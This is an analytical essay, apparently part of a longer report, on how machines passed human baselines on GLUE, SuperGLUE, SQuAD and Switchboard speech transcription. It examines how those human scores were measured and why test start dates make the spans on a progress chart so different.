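SQuAD tests one skill, so a team can build a system for that skill alone. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that could apply general knowledge of language to several tasks. It combines nine existing datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of training examples and others with very few. A system that learned the small tasks from scratch would do badly on them. Teams upload their systems' answers to a website for scoring.

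In two of the nine GLUE tasks, the system judges a single sentence. In three, it judges how close two texts are in meaning, and in the other four, whether one text follows from another or answers it. One of those four, QNLI, is adapted from SQuAD. The system gets a question and one sentence from the passage and decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

Nangia and Bowman compared people with the best system of May 2019, Microsoft's MT-DNN, which they called BigBird. It was a version of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together.

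| GLUE task | What the system judges | Training examples | People | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
| QQP | Whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.6 |
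| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral to another | 393,000 | 92.0 | 87.9 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 2,500 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |

For tasks with two measures, the table gives the first. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies. The two QNLI scores come from slightly different versions of the test.

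For most of these tasks, BERT needs only a simple added classifier. When a task involves two sentences, the developers join them into one sequence. They then feed BERT's output vector for the opening marker into the classifier, which chooses the label. Developers can therefore train one copy of the pretrained model to classify film reviews and another to recognize paraphrases.

Even after pretraining, BERT needed a fair number of labelled examples to reach its average GLUE score of 80.5. When Nangia and Bowman limited it to 5,000 examples per task, its average fell to 75.8. With a limit of 500, it fell to 68.5, slightly below the 70.0 they give for the best system at GLUE's launch.

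Sources differ on the starting score for GLUE. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives 66.5 for a system based on ELMo and 63.7 for the best system without multitask learning or any pretraining beyond individual words. It lists GPT, an early pretrained Transformer from OpenAI, at 72.8 and BERT at 80.2. Using 66.5 instead of 70.0 as the baseline makes the line on the chart steeper but does not change when it reaches the human score.

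### The pronoun task that decided GLUE's passing date

Much of the gap between people and the best system in May 2019 came from WNLI. A typical item begins with "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the system has to decide whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators. Changing only "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer.

No system had scored above 65.1, the result of always giving the more common answer. Some sentences appeared in both the training and development sets with opposite correct answers, so a system that memorised the training examples would get their development versions wrong. Many teams gave up and submitted the common answer every time.

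Microsoft changed MT-DNN to compare the pronoun with each noun it might refer to and choose the closest match in meaning, and its WNLI score rose to 89.0. On 6 June 2019, the system's overall average reached 87.6, half a point above the human average. The next best system on the leaderboard scored 86.3.

WNLI is one of nine equally weighted tasks, so a gain of 23.9 points there adds about 2.7 to the average. Without that gain, Microsoft's system would have scored about 84.9, below the human baseline. The WNLI test has only 146 items, so about 35 pronoun questions determined when machines passed the baseline. Machines would probably have passed it soon anyway because other systems were improving quickly, but the result is weaker evidence of general language ability than an average over nine tasks seems to be.

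By early July the best machine average was 88.4, according to Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper, but machines were ahead of the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. Large leads on a few tasks, such as spotting duplicate questions on Quora, made up for smaller deficits on others.

Machines passed the human baseline on GLUE about 14 months after the test launched, but that baseline had existed for only about two weeks. Nangia and Bowman measured it a year after the launch, when the best systems were already close to it.

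### SuperGLUE

Several of GLUE's designers had a replacement, SuperGLUE, ready by May 2019. They publicly asked for harder tasks, received about 30 proposals, and tried the suitable ones on both BERT and people. They dropped tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks that BERT already did well. SuperGLUE's eight tasks include RTE and the pronoun task (in a different format), which were the two hardest in GLUE.

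Three of the new tasks test reading. In BoolQ, the system reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question that someone typed into Google, such as whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage never mentions Pepsi but says that the Coca-Cola Company bottles the drink, so the answer is no. In MultiRC, each question requires information from several sentences, and any number of the listed answers may be correct. In ReCoRD, the system fills in a name removed from a statement about a news article.

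The other three use shorter texts. In COPA, the system has to identify a cause or an effect. For example, it has to choose whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was caused by the sun rising or by someone cutting the grass. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, such as "board" in "room and board" and in boards nailed across a window. In CommitmentBank, it judges whether a speaker or writer is committed to a claim. Some of the CommitmentBank texts are transcripts of Switchboard calls.

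The best starting baseline scored 71.5. It was BERT with extra training on related datasets before fine-tuning on some of the tasks. People scored 89.8 overall, with 100 on both COPA and the pronoun task. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close and thought significant progress would require substantial new ideas in machine learning.

Facebook's RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, scored 84.6, and Google's T5, with 11 billion adjustable weights, scored 89.3, according to a conference presentation of *DeBERTa*. DeBERTa, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion weights, finally passed the human score. BERT combines a word's meaning and position in one vector, while DeBERTa keeps them in two, so the attention between a pair of words can depend separately on what the words are and how far apart they are. For example, "deep" and "learning" are much more closely connected when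 they are side by side than when they are in different sentences.

A single DeBERTa model passed the human score on the SuperGLUE test on 29 December 2020, scoring 89.9 against 89.8, according to the record for *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* disputes that Microsoft was first, because Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and Microsoft's 90.3 came a day later. But the 90.3 came from an ensemble of DeBERTa models, and the single model had passed the human score a week before Google's entry.

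### Did SuperGLUE fall faster than GLUE?

The passing dates do not support Contextual AI's claim that machines saturated SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE:

| Test | Release | Starting score | Human baseline | Passing score and date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 40.4 | 82.304 | 82.650, 3 January 2018 | About 18 months |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.221 | 91.677, 26 September 2018 | About 27 months |
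| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | Mid-2018 | 66.251 | 89.452 | 89.474, 20 March 2019 | Under 10 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 87.6, 6 June 2019 | About 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 89.9, 29 December 2020 | Nearly 20 months |

For SQuAD 2.0, the starting score and start date come from the first leaderboard entries. The other starting scores are the baselines from each test's launch. Those for SQuAD 1.1 come from version 1.0 of the dataset, on which results were similar.

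SuperGLUE thus lasted almost six months longer than GLUE. That figure counts SuperGLUE from May 2019, when its paper was available and Nangia and Bowman cited it. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* dates SuperGLUE to late 2019, which would make its span a little over a year.

The claim is stronger if "saturated" means that machines had come close to the human score. T5 scored 89.3, which closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting baseline and the human score. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, dates this score to 2019, which would be within eight months of SuperGLUE's release. That date may be wrong, because the site's chart also includes a GLUE score for BERT by mistake. If it is right, machines then took about a year to gain the last half point.

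SuperGLUE was of little use for comparing systems after that. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the test could probably detect only a little more progress. According to CodeSOTA, active competition ended in 2022 with a top score of 91.3.

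## What "human performance" means on these tests

Every date the last two sections give for machines passing humans depends on a human score. Different groups of people, or the same people with more time, have produced different scores on the same tests. Some of these differences are much larger than the margins by which machines beat the human scores.

### The 4 per cent figure

Before 2016, speech researchers usually put the human error rate in transcribing telephone conversations at 4 per cent. Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a paper that cited only a "personal communication". The paper gave no data, so nobody could check who had transcribed the speech or how carefully.

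The figure still helped prompt Saon and colleagues at IBM to measure human accuracy themselves, because Microsoft's 5.9 per cent looked high next to it. They expected an error rate close to 4 per cent on Switchboard, but their best transcriber only got down to 5.1. On CallHome, they expected a rate near Microsoft's 11.3 per cent, but the same transcriber scored 6.8.

If the human baseline had stayed at 4 per cent, even IBM's 2021 record error rate of 4.3 per cent would not have matched it under the original scoring.

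### How Microsoft and IBM measured people

Microsoft sent dozens of hours of recordings to a large transcription company every week. One week it added the NIST calls to the batch without comment, to see how professionals perform in their ordinary work. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected mistakes.

The transcribers and the machine both received the calls as separate segments, each a sentence or part of one from a single side of the line. This made the speakers easier to tell apart, but it also removed the other half of the conversation, so a transcriber might hear "no, the second one" without the context of the question.

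*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a later paper by Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the Microsoft team, reports that the team adjusted the human transcripts before scoring, partly by trial and error, to remove systematic mismatches with the reference. Stolcke and Droppo admitted that this was in effect "cheating" in favour of the people. Without the adjustments, the human error rate would have been higher than 5.9 per cent.

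IBM's supplier, Appen, knew that its transcripts would be used to measure human performance. It chose three transcribers and a senior checker for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcript. All four were native speakers of American English. For each hour of speech, each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours and listened three or four times. The checker then spent up to two more hours and listened once or twice. At that rate, one transcript of the 2.1 hours of Switchboard speech took roughly 30 hours.

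| IBM's transcribers | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, before check | CallHome, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM scored all three skilled transcribers on the test, then chose Transcriber 2's checked work as its human baseline. After checking, the three had an average error rate of 5.3 per cent on Switchboard and 7.4 per cent on CallHome. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5 per cent on Switchboard, which was better than one of the three transcribers but slightly worse than their average.

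The two companies' Switchboard results are closer than their dispute suggests. Before IBM's extra check, its transcribers averaged 5.7 per cent, close to Microsoft's 5.9. Most of the remaining difference comes from that check and from IBM's use of the best transcriber's score.

The gap on CallHome is real, since even IBM's worst unchecked transcript had far fewer errors than Microsoft's. Saon and colleagues traced much of it to missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo thought this was probably because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation. That would help most with calls between friends and relatives, who mention people and events without explaining them, and would also give transcribers time to get used to a voice.

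Microsoft's 11.3 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how well people do with the same input as the machine, but IBM's 6.8 per cent is a better estimate of how well they can transcribe a family phone call. Stolcke and Droppo acknowledged that their method had denied people a possible advantage over the machines of the time.

### Why there is no single true error rate

The Linguistic Data Consortium has also compared transcribers with each other, using a NIST test from 2003. When the transcribers worked extremely carefully, their transcripts differed by 4.1 to 4.5 per cent. Under guidelines for quick transcription, they differed by 9.6 per cent. The calls in this test were between strangers, as in Switchboard, but the recordings are different, so the figures are only roughly comparable with 5.1 and 5.9 per cent.

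The consortium measured disagreement between people, and in a sense so did Microsoft and IBM, because people also wrote the reference transcript. Suppose two transcribers each get 2 per cent of the words wrong, in different places. Their transcripts will differ by about 4 per cent, so if one is the reference, the other will appear to have an error rate of about 4 per cent. The measured error rates of both people and machines therefore include some of the reference's mistakes.

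Some disagreements have no right answer. In both companies' results, people often confused "a" with "the" and "was" with "is", which can sound nearly the same in fast speech. Transcribers also cannot tell from a recording how a family spells a nickname. In one CallHome conversation, the callers mention someone whose name the reference spells "Bentsy". Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times.

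Shared rules for doubtful cases would raise agreement, but Stolcke and Droppo pointed out that this would not necessarily mean the transcribers had understood the speech in the same way. They also saw no obvious limit to how much effort transcribers could make. IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them discuss their disagreements, which would probably have lowered the human error rate further.

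The rate also depends on who is speaking. Across the 40 Switchboard speakers, the human error rate Microsoft measured averaged 6.2 per cent per speaker, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. IBM objected that 36 of these speakers also appear in the training data. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on the four new speakers (7.5 per cent against 5.9 for the others), but so did the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice (7.7 per cent against 6.0). Four speakers are a very small sample, but they seem to have been harder for both people and the system to transcribe. This weakens IBM's objection, though it does not explain why IBM's system did worse on four other NIST test sets.

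### People and machines on the corrected transcript

When Faria and colleagues corrected the Switchboard reference in 2022, they also bought new human transcripts. Two services labelled the speakers: Rev.com, at $1.25 a minute, had an error rate of 4.84 per cent, and TranscribeMe's "verbatim" service, at $2.75 a minute, had 4.33 per cent. Two other services had error rates of 11.7 and 13.0 per cent, but they did not label the speakers, so the researchers had to score them against a reference that merged the two sides of each call. Merging may have put some overlapping words in the wrong order.

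IBM's 2021 system had an error rate of 2.3 per cent under the same rules, about half that of the best human service. The comparison was not quite equal. The system received the reference segmentation, which marks where each utterance starts and ends, while the human services received whole recordings, as they would from an ordinary customer.

Faria and colleagues tested five other speech recognition systems with and without the segmentation, which lowered their error rates by between 0.01 and 1.3 percentage points. IBM's lead over the best human service was 2.0 points, so the segmentation probably does not explain all of it. The linguist who corrected the reference could consult the four human transcripts but none of the machine ones, which favoured people.

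Much of the human error came from omissions. Transcribers tend to leave out words that add little, such as the repeats when a caller stutters "I, I, I think so". A customer may prefer this, but the scoring program counts each missing word as an error. Faria and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, which ignores omissions. All four human services, including the two with high error rates, scored between 97.2 and 97.5 per cent.

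The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Microsoft's commercial system made slightly fewer errors than Rev.com (4.50 per cent against 4.84) but had lower precision (96.4 per cent against 97.3). IBM's system beat every human service on both measures, which is good evidence that it was more accurate than ordinary paid transcription. Faria and colleagues did not rescore the work of IBM's three careful transcribers, so their results do not show how the system would compare with those three.

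### How SQuAD turns agreement into a human score

The human score on SQuAD also measures how often people agree on an answer. Each test question has at least three answers, one from the worker who wrote the question and the rest from other workers. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human's attempt and scored it against the others.

The workers who supplied the extra answers had to select the shortest phrase in the passage that answered the question. The researchers suggested a pace of five questions every two minutes. At $9 an hour, this comes to about six cents a question.

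A system's answer can match any of the three or more reference answers, while the person's answer has one fewer to match. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of human baselines in language tests, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) concluded that this probably makes the human score too low.

Exact match penalizes people especially heavily. In one of Rajpurkar and colleagues' examples, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough". Both had evidently found the right place in the passage, but if only the first answer is accepted, the second scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human mismatches were of this kind rather than real disagreements about the answer.

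The scores for different types of answer fit this explanation. On the development questions, people scored an F1 of 95.4 when the answer was a person's name, where it is usually clear which words to include. They scored 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, such as "returned to Earth".

Some questions were also faulty. The researchers examined 192 questions by hand and judged that 6.1 per cent had no unique answer or had an answer they disagreed with. Even a perfect reader would lose points on some of these.

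### Why SQuAD has several human scores

The 2016 paper reports human scores of 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, whereas the leaderboard lists 82.304 and 91.221. The paper used version 1.0 of the dataset and the leaderboard uses version 1.1. It is unclear what changed between them. Rajpurkar and colleagues found machine results similar on the two versions, so the change seems to have affected human scores much more.

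The low test score may have been an anomaly in the first version. The researchers had divided the articles between the test and development sets at random, yet the same method gave people an F1 of 90.5 on the development questions, close to the later leaderboard figure.

When machines passed people depends on which of these scores is used. By the paper's scores, machines would have passed people on exact match by November 2017 and on F1 by January 2018. By the leaderboard's scores, they passed people on exact match in January 2018 and on F1 in September 2018.

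A different method gave a much lower human score on SQuAD. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced a rival test based on CNN articles. To find out whether it was harder for people than SQuAD, they gave four English speakers 1,000 questions from each. On SQuAD, the four scored 65.0 on exact match and 80.7 on F1, about ten points below the original human F1 for the development questions.

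The four were probably not worse readers than the crowdworkers. The original method compares workers who all followed the same instruction to choose the shortest phrase, so they would tend to start and end an answer at the same words. An outsider may choose "in 1996" where they chose "1996", and Trischler and colleagues used this example to show how good answers can fail exact match.

If the human baseline on SQuAD had been 80.7, AI would have nearly matched it within five months, because the Salesforce system of 1 November 2016 scored 80.4 on the test questions. Later researchers, however, measured human scores well above the leaderboard figure.

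SQuAD 2.0 changed the method again. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, its creators paid people $10.50 an hour, suggested they spend a minute on each question, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer as the human answer.

| Human measurement on SQuAD | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, test questions (2016 paper) | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Version 1.0, development questions (2016 paper) | 80.3 | 90.5 |
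| 1,000 development questions (Trischler and colleagues) | 65.0 | 80.7 |
| Version 1.1, test questions (leaderboard) | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Version 2.0, test questions (leaderboard) | 86.8 | 89.5 |

The two human scores are much closer together on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1. One reason is that a question with no answer allows no partial credit, because a person either abstains or does not. The majority vote probably also helped by removing one person's unusual wording.

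### GLUE and the vote of five

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman used the same method on all nine tasks. They hired crowdworkers through the Hybrid platform and paid them an average of $17 an hour for the main work. To qualify, workers had to get 65 per cent of the 20 practice examples right. This requirement mainly excluded people who made no effort, because the threshold was low and the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones.

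Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for the pronoun task, WNLI). On most tasks, the majority answer counted as the human answer.

The human score on GLUE is therefore the score of a group. Voting can make a large difference. If each worker is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is:

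10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

In practice the gain is smaller, because an ambiguous sentence tends to mislead several people in the same way. But the human average on GLUE, 87.1, is probably still higher than a typical worker would score alone.

Other features of the method lowered the human score, most clearly on Quora's duplicate questions, where people scored nine points below the best machine. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels, and they did not have the guidelines used to create those labels. The workers had only 20 labelled examples from which to learn what Quora counted as a duplicate, while the machines had 364,000.

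To see how much unclear rules mattered, Nangia and Bowman looked only at items on which all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7, and the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Choosing items by human agreement was bound to favor people. Even so, the human score on the Quora task rose by nine points while BERT's rose by only about three, which supports the idea that unclear labels had hurt people more.

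Expertise also mattered on CoLA, the grammar task, where the crowdworkers scored 66.4. In an earlier study, five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority answers scored 71.3.

Replacing the crowdworkers with these linguists on that one task would add 4.9 points to one of nine equally weighted scores, raising the overall human average by about half a point, to 87.6. Microsoft's system had the same score when it passed the human baseline in June 2019. The best machine score had reached 88.4 by early July, so the change would have delayed the passing date by a month at most. Using experts on all nine tasks might have delayed it longer.

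### SuperGLUE's mixture of methods

Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks from earlier papers and measured the other four themselves. They paid crowdworkers an average of $23.75 an hour and let them practise on up to 30 examples. Only workers who scored at or above the median on these examples could continue, which was a stricter filter than GLUE's. As with GLUE, five workers labelled each item and the majority answer counted.

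| SuperGLUE task | Human score | Test items people answered | Whose answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five |
| CommitmentBank | 95.8 | 100 of 250 | Majority of five |
| COPA | 100.0 | 100 of 500 | Majority of five |
| Pronoun task | 100.0 | All 146 | Majority of five |
| RTE | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | All 166 questions | Majority of four |
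| WiC | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 | Individuals, averaged |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | All 10,000 | 2,257 crowdworkers |

For tasks with two measures, the table gives the first. The RTE sample comes from GLUE's version of the test.

The overall human score of 89.8 thus mixes groups with individuals, and it also has a large margin of error. On BoolQ, where humans scored 89 on 100 items, the 95 per cent margin is about six points either way. One more correct human answer would have raised the BoolQ score by one point and the overall average by 0.125. DeBERTa passed the human score by only 0.1, so its passing date depends on a difference smaller than the effect of one yes-or-no answer.

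The choice of tasks also affected the human score, because Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which people had little or no lead over BERT. On one test of whether sentences mean the same thing, for example, BERT scored 91.9 and the human workers scored 84. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the human results depended on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were. Tasks that confused briefly trained workers were therefore more likely to be dropped, which made people look better on the final test than they might on language tasks in general.

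### Tedeschi and colleagues' critique

Tedeschi and colleagues examined these methods and concluded that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman language ability. They said the "most glaring problem" was that people and machines mostly answered different sets of items. SuperGLUE has ten parts, including two extra diagnostic sets, and people answered the full test on only three of them.

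Using a random sample seems less of a problem than they suggest. It gives a less precise score than the full test, but it does not favour either side. The imprecision matters when the margin is as small as DeBERTa's, but it cannot explain a machine lead of 7.8 points on MultiRC.

The complaint about wrong labels is stronger. In one BoolQ item, the passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, but the official answer is yes. In a MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A careful person will get at least one of these wrong. A machine trained on thousands of similar items may score well by picking up the habits of the people who wrote the labels.

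Tedeschi and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the official answer. In one of these, participants had to decide whether "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". The official answer is yes, but 17 people said no and seven said yes. The researchers had listed all three items as doubtful elsewhere in the paper, so the experiment confirms that bad items exist but does not show how common they are.

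They also suggested that low pay may have reduced human scores. The ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, less than a sixth of what Wang and colleagues paid. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying pay.

The critique pays less attention to the choices that raised human scores, such as majority votes and the exclusion of weaker workers. It is hard to say whether the errors raise or lower human scores overall. Tedeschi and colleagues themselves accepted that, without better measurements, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either.

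### Average, trained, expert and best-possible performance

"Human performance" can mean at least four things. Average performance is the typical score of people from a stated population, such as all adults in a country. Trained performance is the score of people who have learned the rules of the task, and expert performance is the score of people with professional skill in it. Best-possible performance is what the most capable people could achieve with as much time and help as they wanted.

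Tedeschi and colleagues contrast language tests with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and not just a typical club player, to be considered superhuman.

| Human baseline | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Switchboard and CallHome, Microsoft | Experts doing routine work |
| Switchboard and CallHome, IBM | The best of three selected experts, with extra time and a checker |
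| SQuAD 1.1 | One crowdworker with brief instructions |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The majority answer of several crowdworkers |
| GLUE | The majority answer of five briefly trained non-experts |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly the majority answer of briefly trained non-experts |

None of these baselines measures the average performance of a whole population. The SQuAD 1.1 figure comes closest because it uses one person's answer, but paid online workers are not typical of adults. IBM's figure comes closest to the best possible human performance, although its transcribers could still have improved.

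The chart therefore compares machines with different kinds of people. On Switchboard, machines had to match professional transcribers, while on GLUE they had to match people who had just learned the task from 20 examples. This made the speech target harder to reach, but it cannot explain much of the difference between the two spans, because machine error rates on Switchboard were still around 15 per cent in the mid-2000s, far above any of the human figures, including the one for quick transcription.

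### Recent standards for human baselines

Tedeschi and colleagues recommended that researchers train and pay people properly, describe who they were and how they worked, and publish each person's answers. Others can then recalculate the human score by a different rule, such as an average instead of a majority vote. Microsoft had already submitted its human transcripts to the Linguistic Data Consortium for publication.

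*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people they tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Developers who call a baseline "expert" should name the field of expertise. They should also report any important differences between the human and machine tests, and explain why if they have no human baseline. Microsoft's 2016 report would not fully meet this standard because it does not give the number of transcribers. IBM's would come much closer.

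*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) urges benchmark developers to learn from cognitive science, where researchers have spent decades working out how to compare computer models with human judgments.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a single kind of human baseline for many abilities. People and machines should do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

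GLUE could not have met the first of these conditions, because no worker could study 364,000 pairs of Quora questions. That condition is easier to meet now that people can give a model written instructions and a few examples for a new task, as they would a person.

Unlike any of the older baselines, the second condition would estimate average performance in a known population. It would not always set a demanding target. A representative sample of adults would probably make more mistakes transcribing a phone call than Microsoft's professionals, so a machine could reach this baseline and still be worse than professional transcribers.

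## Why one span is fifteen years and the other under two

A test's span is the time from its start date to its passing date. The choice of human score affects only the passing date, moving it by months for Switchboard and SQuAD. The start date is much less settled, and choosing a different one can change the span by more than a decade.

### The spans under different choices

Speech recognition has three possible start dates: 1992, when a paper described the Switchboard recordings; March 2000, when NIST ran its test; and the first year of the line on the chart. Our World in Data does not say which tests the chart's earliest scores, from 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006, came from. Only MNIST and Switchboard are old enough to have scores from that period, so a Switchboard line longer than a decade has to begin in one of those four years. Voronoi gives 2017 as the year machines passed people on the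 chart. A line that began in 2002 would be fifteen years long, which may be where the usual figure comes from.

| Test | Start | Human baseline and passing date | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992, paper on the recordings | 5.9%, October 2016 | About 24 years |
| Switchboard | 1992, paper on the recordings | 5.1%, August 2017 | About 25 years |
| Switchboard | March 2000, NIST test | 5.9%, October 2016 | 16 years 7 months |
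| Switchboard | March 2000, NIST test | 5.1%, August 2017 | 17 years 5 months |
| Switchboard | 1998, 2002, 2003 or 2006, chart | 2017 | 19, 15, 14 or 11 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | Exact match 77.0 (2016 paper), 25 July 2017 | About 13 months |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | F1 86.8 (2016 paper), 17 November 2017 | About 17 months |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | Exact match 82.304, 3 January 2018 | About 18 months |
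| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | F1 91.221, 26 September 2018 | About 27 months |

The SQuAD passing dates come from Stanford University's leaderboard. The reading span is under two years except when measured by the leaderboard's F1 score. The shortest speech span in the table, 11 years, is almost five times the longest reading span, so speech recognition took much longer whichever of these dates are used.

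Other results besides Microsoft's support the August 2017 date for speech. Gabriel Synnaeve's *wer are we*, a running list of published speech recognition results, lists another system at 5.1 per cent in September 2017 and one at 5.0 per cent in December. The years Voronoi gives for AI passing human scores are less reliable. For example, it gives 2020 for GLUE, although Microsoft's system passed the human average in June 2019.

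### Two start dates sixteen years apart

Machines matched the human score on Switchboard in October 2016 and on SQuAD in January 2018, only fifteen months later. The tests themselves came out sixteen years and three months apart. The difference between the two spans is the gap between the start dates minus the gap between the passing dates:

16 years 3 months − 1 year 3 months = 15 years

The start dates account for the whole difference. The passing dates slightly reduce it, because machines matched people on Switchboard before they did in reading comprehension. The short, steep line for reading next to the long, shallow one for speech is therefore not evidence that reading is easier for a machine.

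If NIST had released its test in June 2016, the same month as SQuAD, Switchboard's span would have been four months with Microsoft's human baseline and fourteen with IBM's, both shorter than SQuAD's eighteen. But the best speech systems already had error rates of about 6.6 per cent by June 2016, and nobody would have launched a test that machines had almost passed. Designers choose tasks that are hard for the systems of the day, so a span partly reflects what they thought was worth testing.

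The opposite case is harder to judge. If Stanford had released SQuAD in 2000, its span might have been about eighteen years, or it might have been shorter because its many questions could have drawn more researchers to the problem.

### Reading tests before SQuAD

Researchers were working on machine reading long before 2016. Rajpurkar and colleagues trace the data-driven approach to Deep Read, a 1999 system by Lynette Hirschman and three co-authors. Hirschman's team collected 600 real reading questions for American children in the third to sixth grades (roughly ages 8 to 12), and Deep Read found answers by matching patterns of words. In 2000, two other teams improved on its results, one with a rule-based system and the other with logistic regression.

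| Year | Test | Questions | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Deep Read | 600 | School reading exercises |
| 2000 | TREC-QA | 1,479 | Edited search queries with free-form answers |
| 2013 | MCTest | 2,640 | Multiple choice on short stories |
| 2015 | WikiQA | 3,047 | Search queries that a sentence from Wikipedia answers |
| 2015 | CNN/Daily Mail | 1.4 million | Names blanked out of news summaries |
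| 2015 | Children's Book Test | 688,000 | Words blanked out of children's books |
| 2016 | SQuAD | 107,785 | Questions that a phrase in the passage answers |

TREC-QA is a slightly different task, because the system has to search a large collection of documents for the answer instead of reading one passage. The annual evaluations that TREC-QA came from led to many of the methods in Watson, IBM's system for playing the quiz show Jeopardy!

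The chart includes none of the earlier tests. About nineteen years passed between Deep Read and January 2018, which is longer than the speech span measured from the NIST test. The chart's label is "reading comprehension", and research on that ability began before SQuAD, although passing SQuAD is not the same as passing Deep Read's questions.

For a fair comparison, speech must also be measured from its early common tests. DARPA's go back to at least 1988, about 28 years before October 2016, according to *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide credited to NIST. Speech took about one and a half times as long as reading when both are measured from early common tests, and about eleven times as long when they are measured from the NIST test and SQuAD.

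### How the chart scales the scores

Contextual AI gives this formula for the height of each point on the chart:

(X − human) / |start − human|

X is the machine's score, and the vertical bars give the absolute value of the gap. The starting baseline is therefore at −1 and the human score at 0.

On SQuAD's F1, the start is 51.0 and the human score is 91.221, a gap of 40.221 points. Salesforce's system of November 2016 scored 80.383:

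(80.383 − 91.221) / 40.221 = −0.27

It had covered 73 per cent of the distance. BERT's 93.160, in October 2018, comes out at +0.05.

The height of each point depends on how much work the test's designers put into their own program, because that program sets the baseline. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried a much simpler program, which looked for phrases surrounded by words from the question and had an F1 of 20.0. With that score as the baseline, the Salesforce system would be at −0.15 on the chart, or 85 per cent of the way to the human score. With the AI Index's later starting score of 67.75, it would be at −0.46, or 54 per cent of the way.

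A weak starting baseline makes the curve steeper at first and flatter near the human score. It also makes a machine's later lead over people look smaller, because the formula divides the lead by a larger starting gap. It does not change the passing date, because every line crosses zero when the machine and human scores are equal. The average slope also stays the same, at one divided by the span, because every line climbs one unit over its span.

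The formula needs adjusting for error rates, because lower is better. Cambridge University's system had an error rate of 19.3 per cent on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, 13.4 points above Microsoft's human figure of 5.9. The formula as written would put the system at +1, above people, and the line would fall as machines improved. Changing the numerator to human − X corrects this, as does using accuracy (100 minus the error rate).

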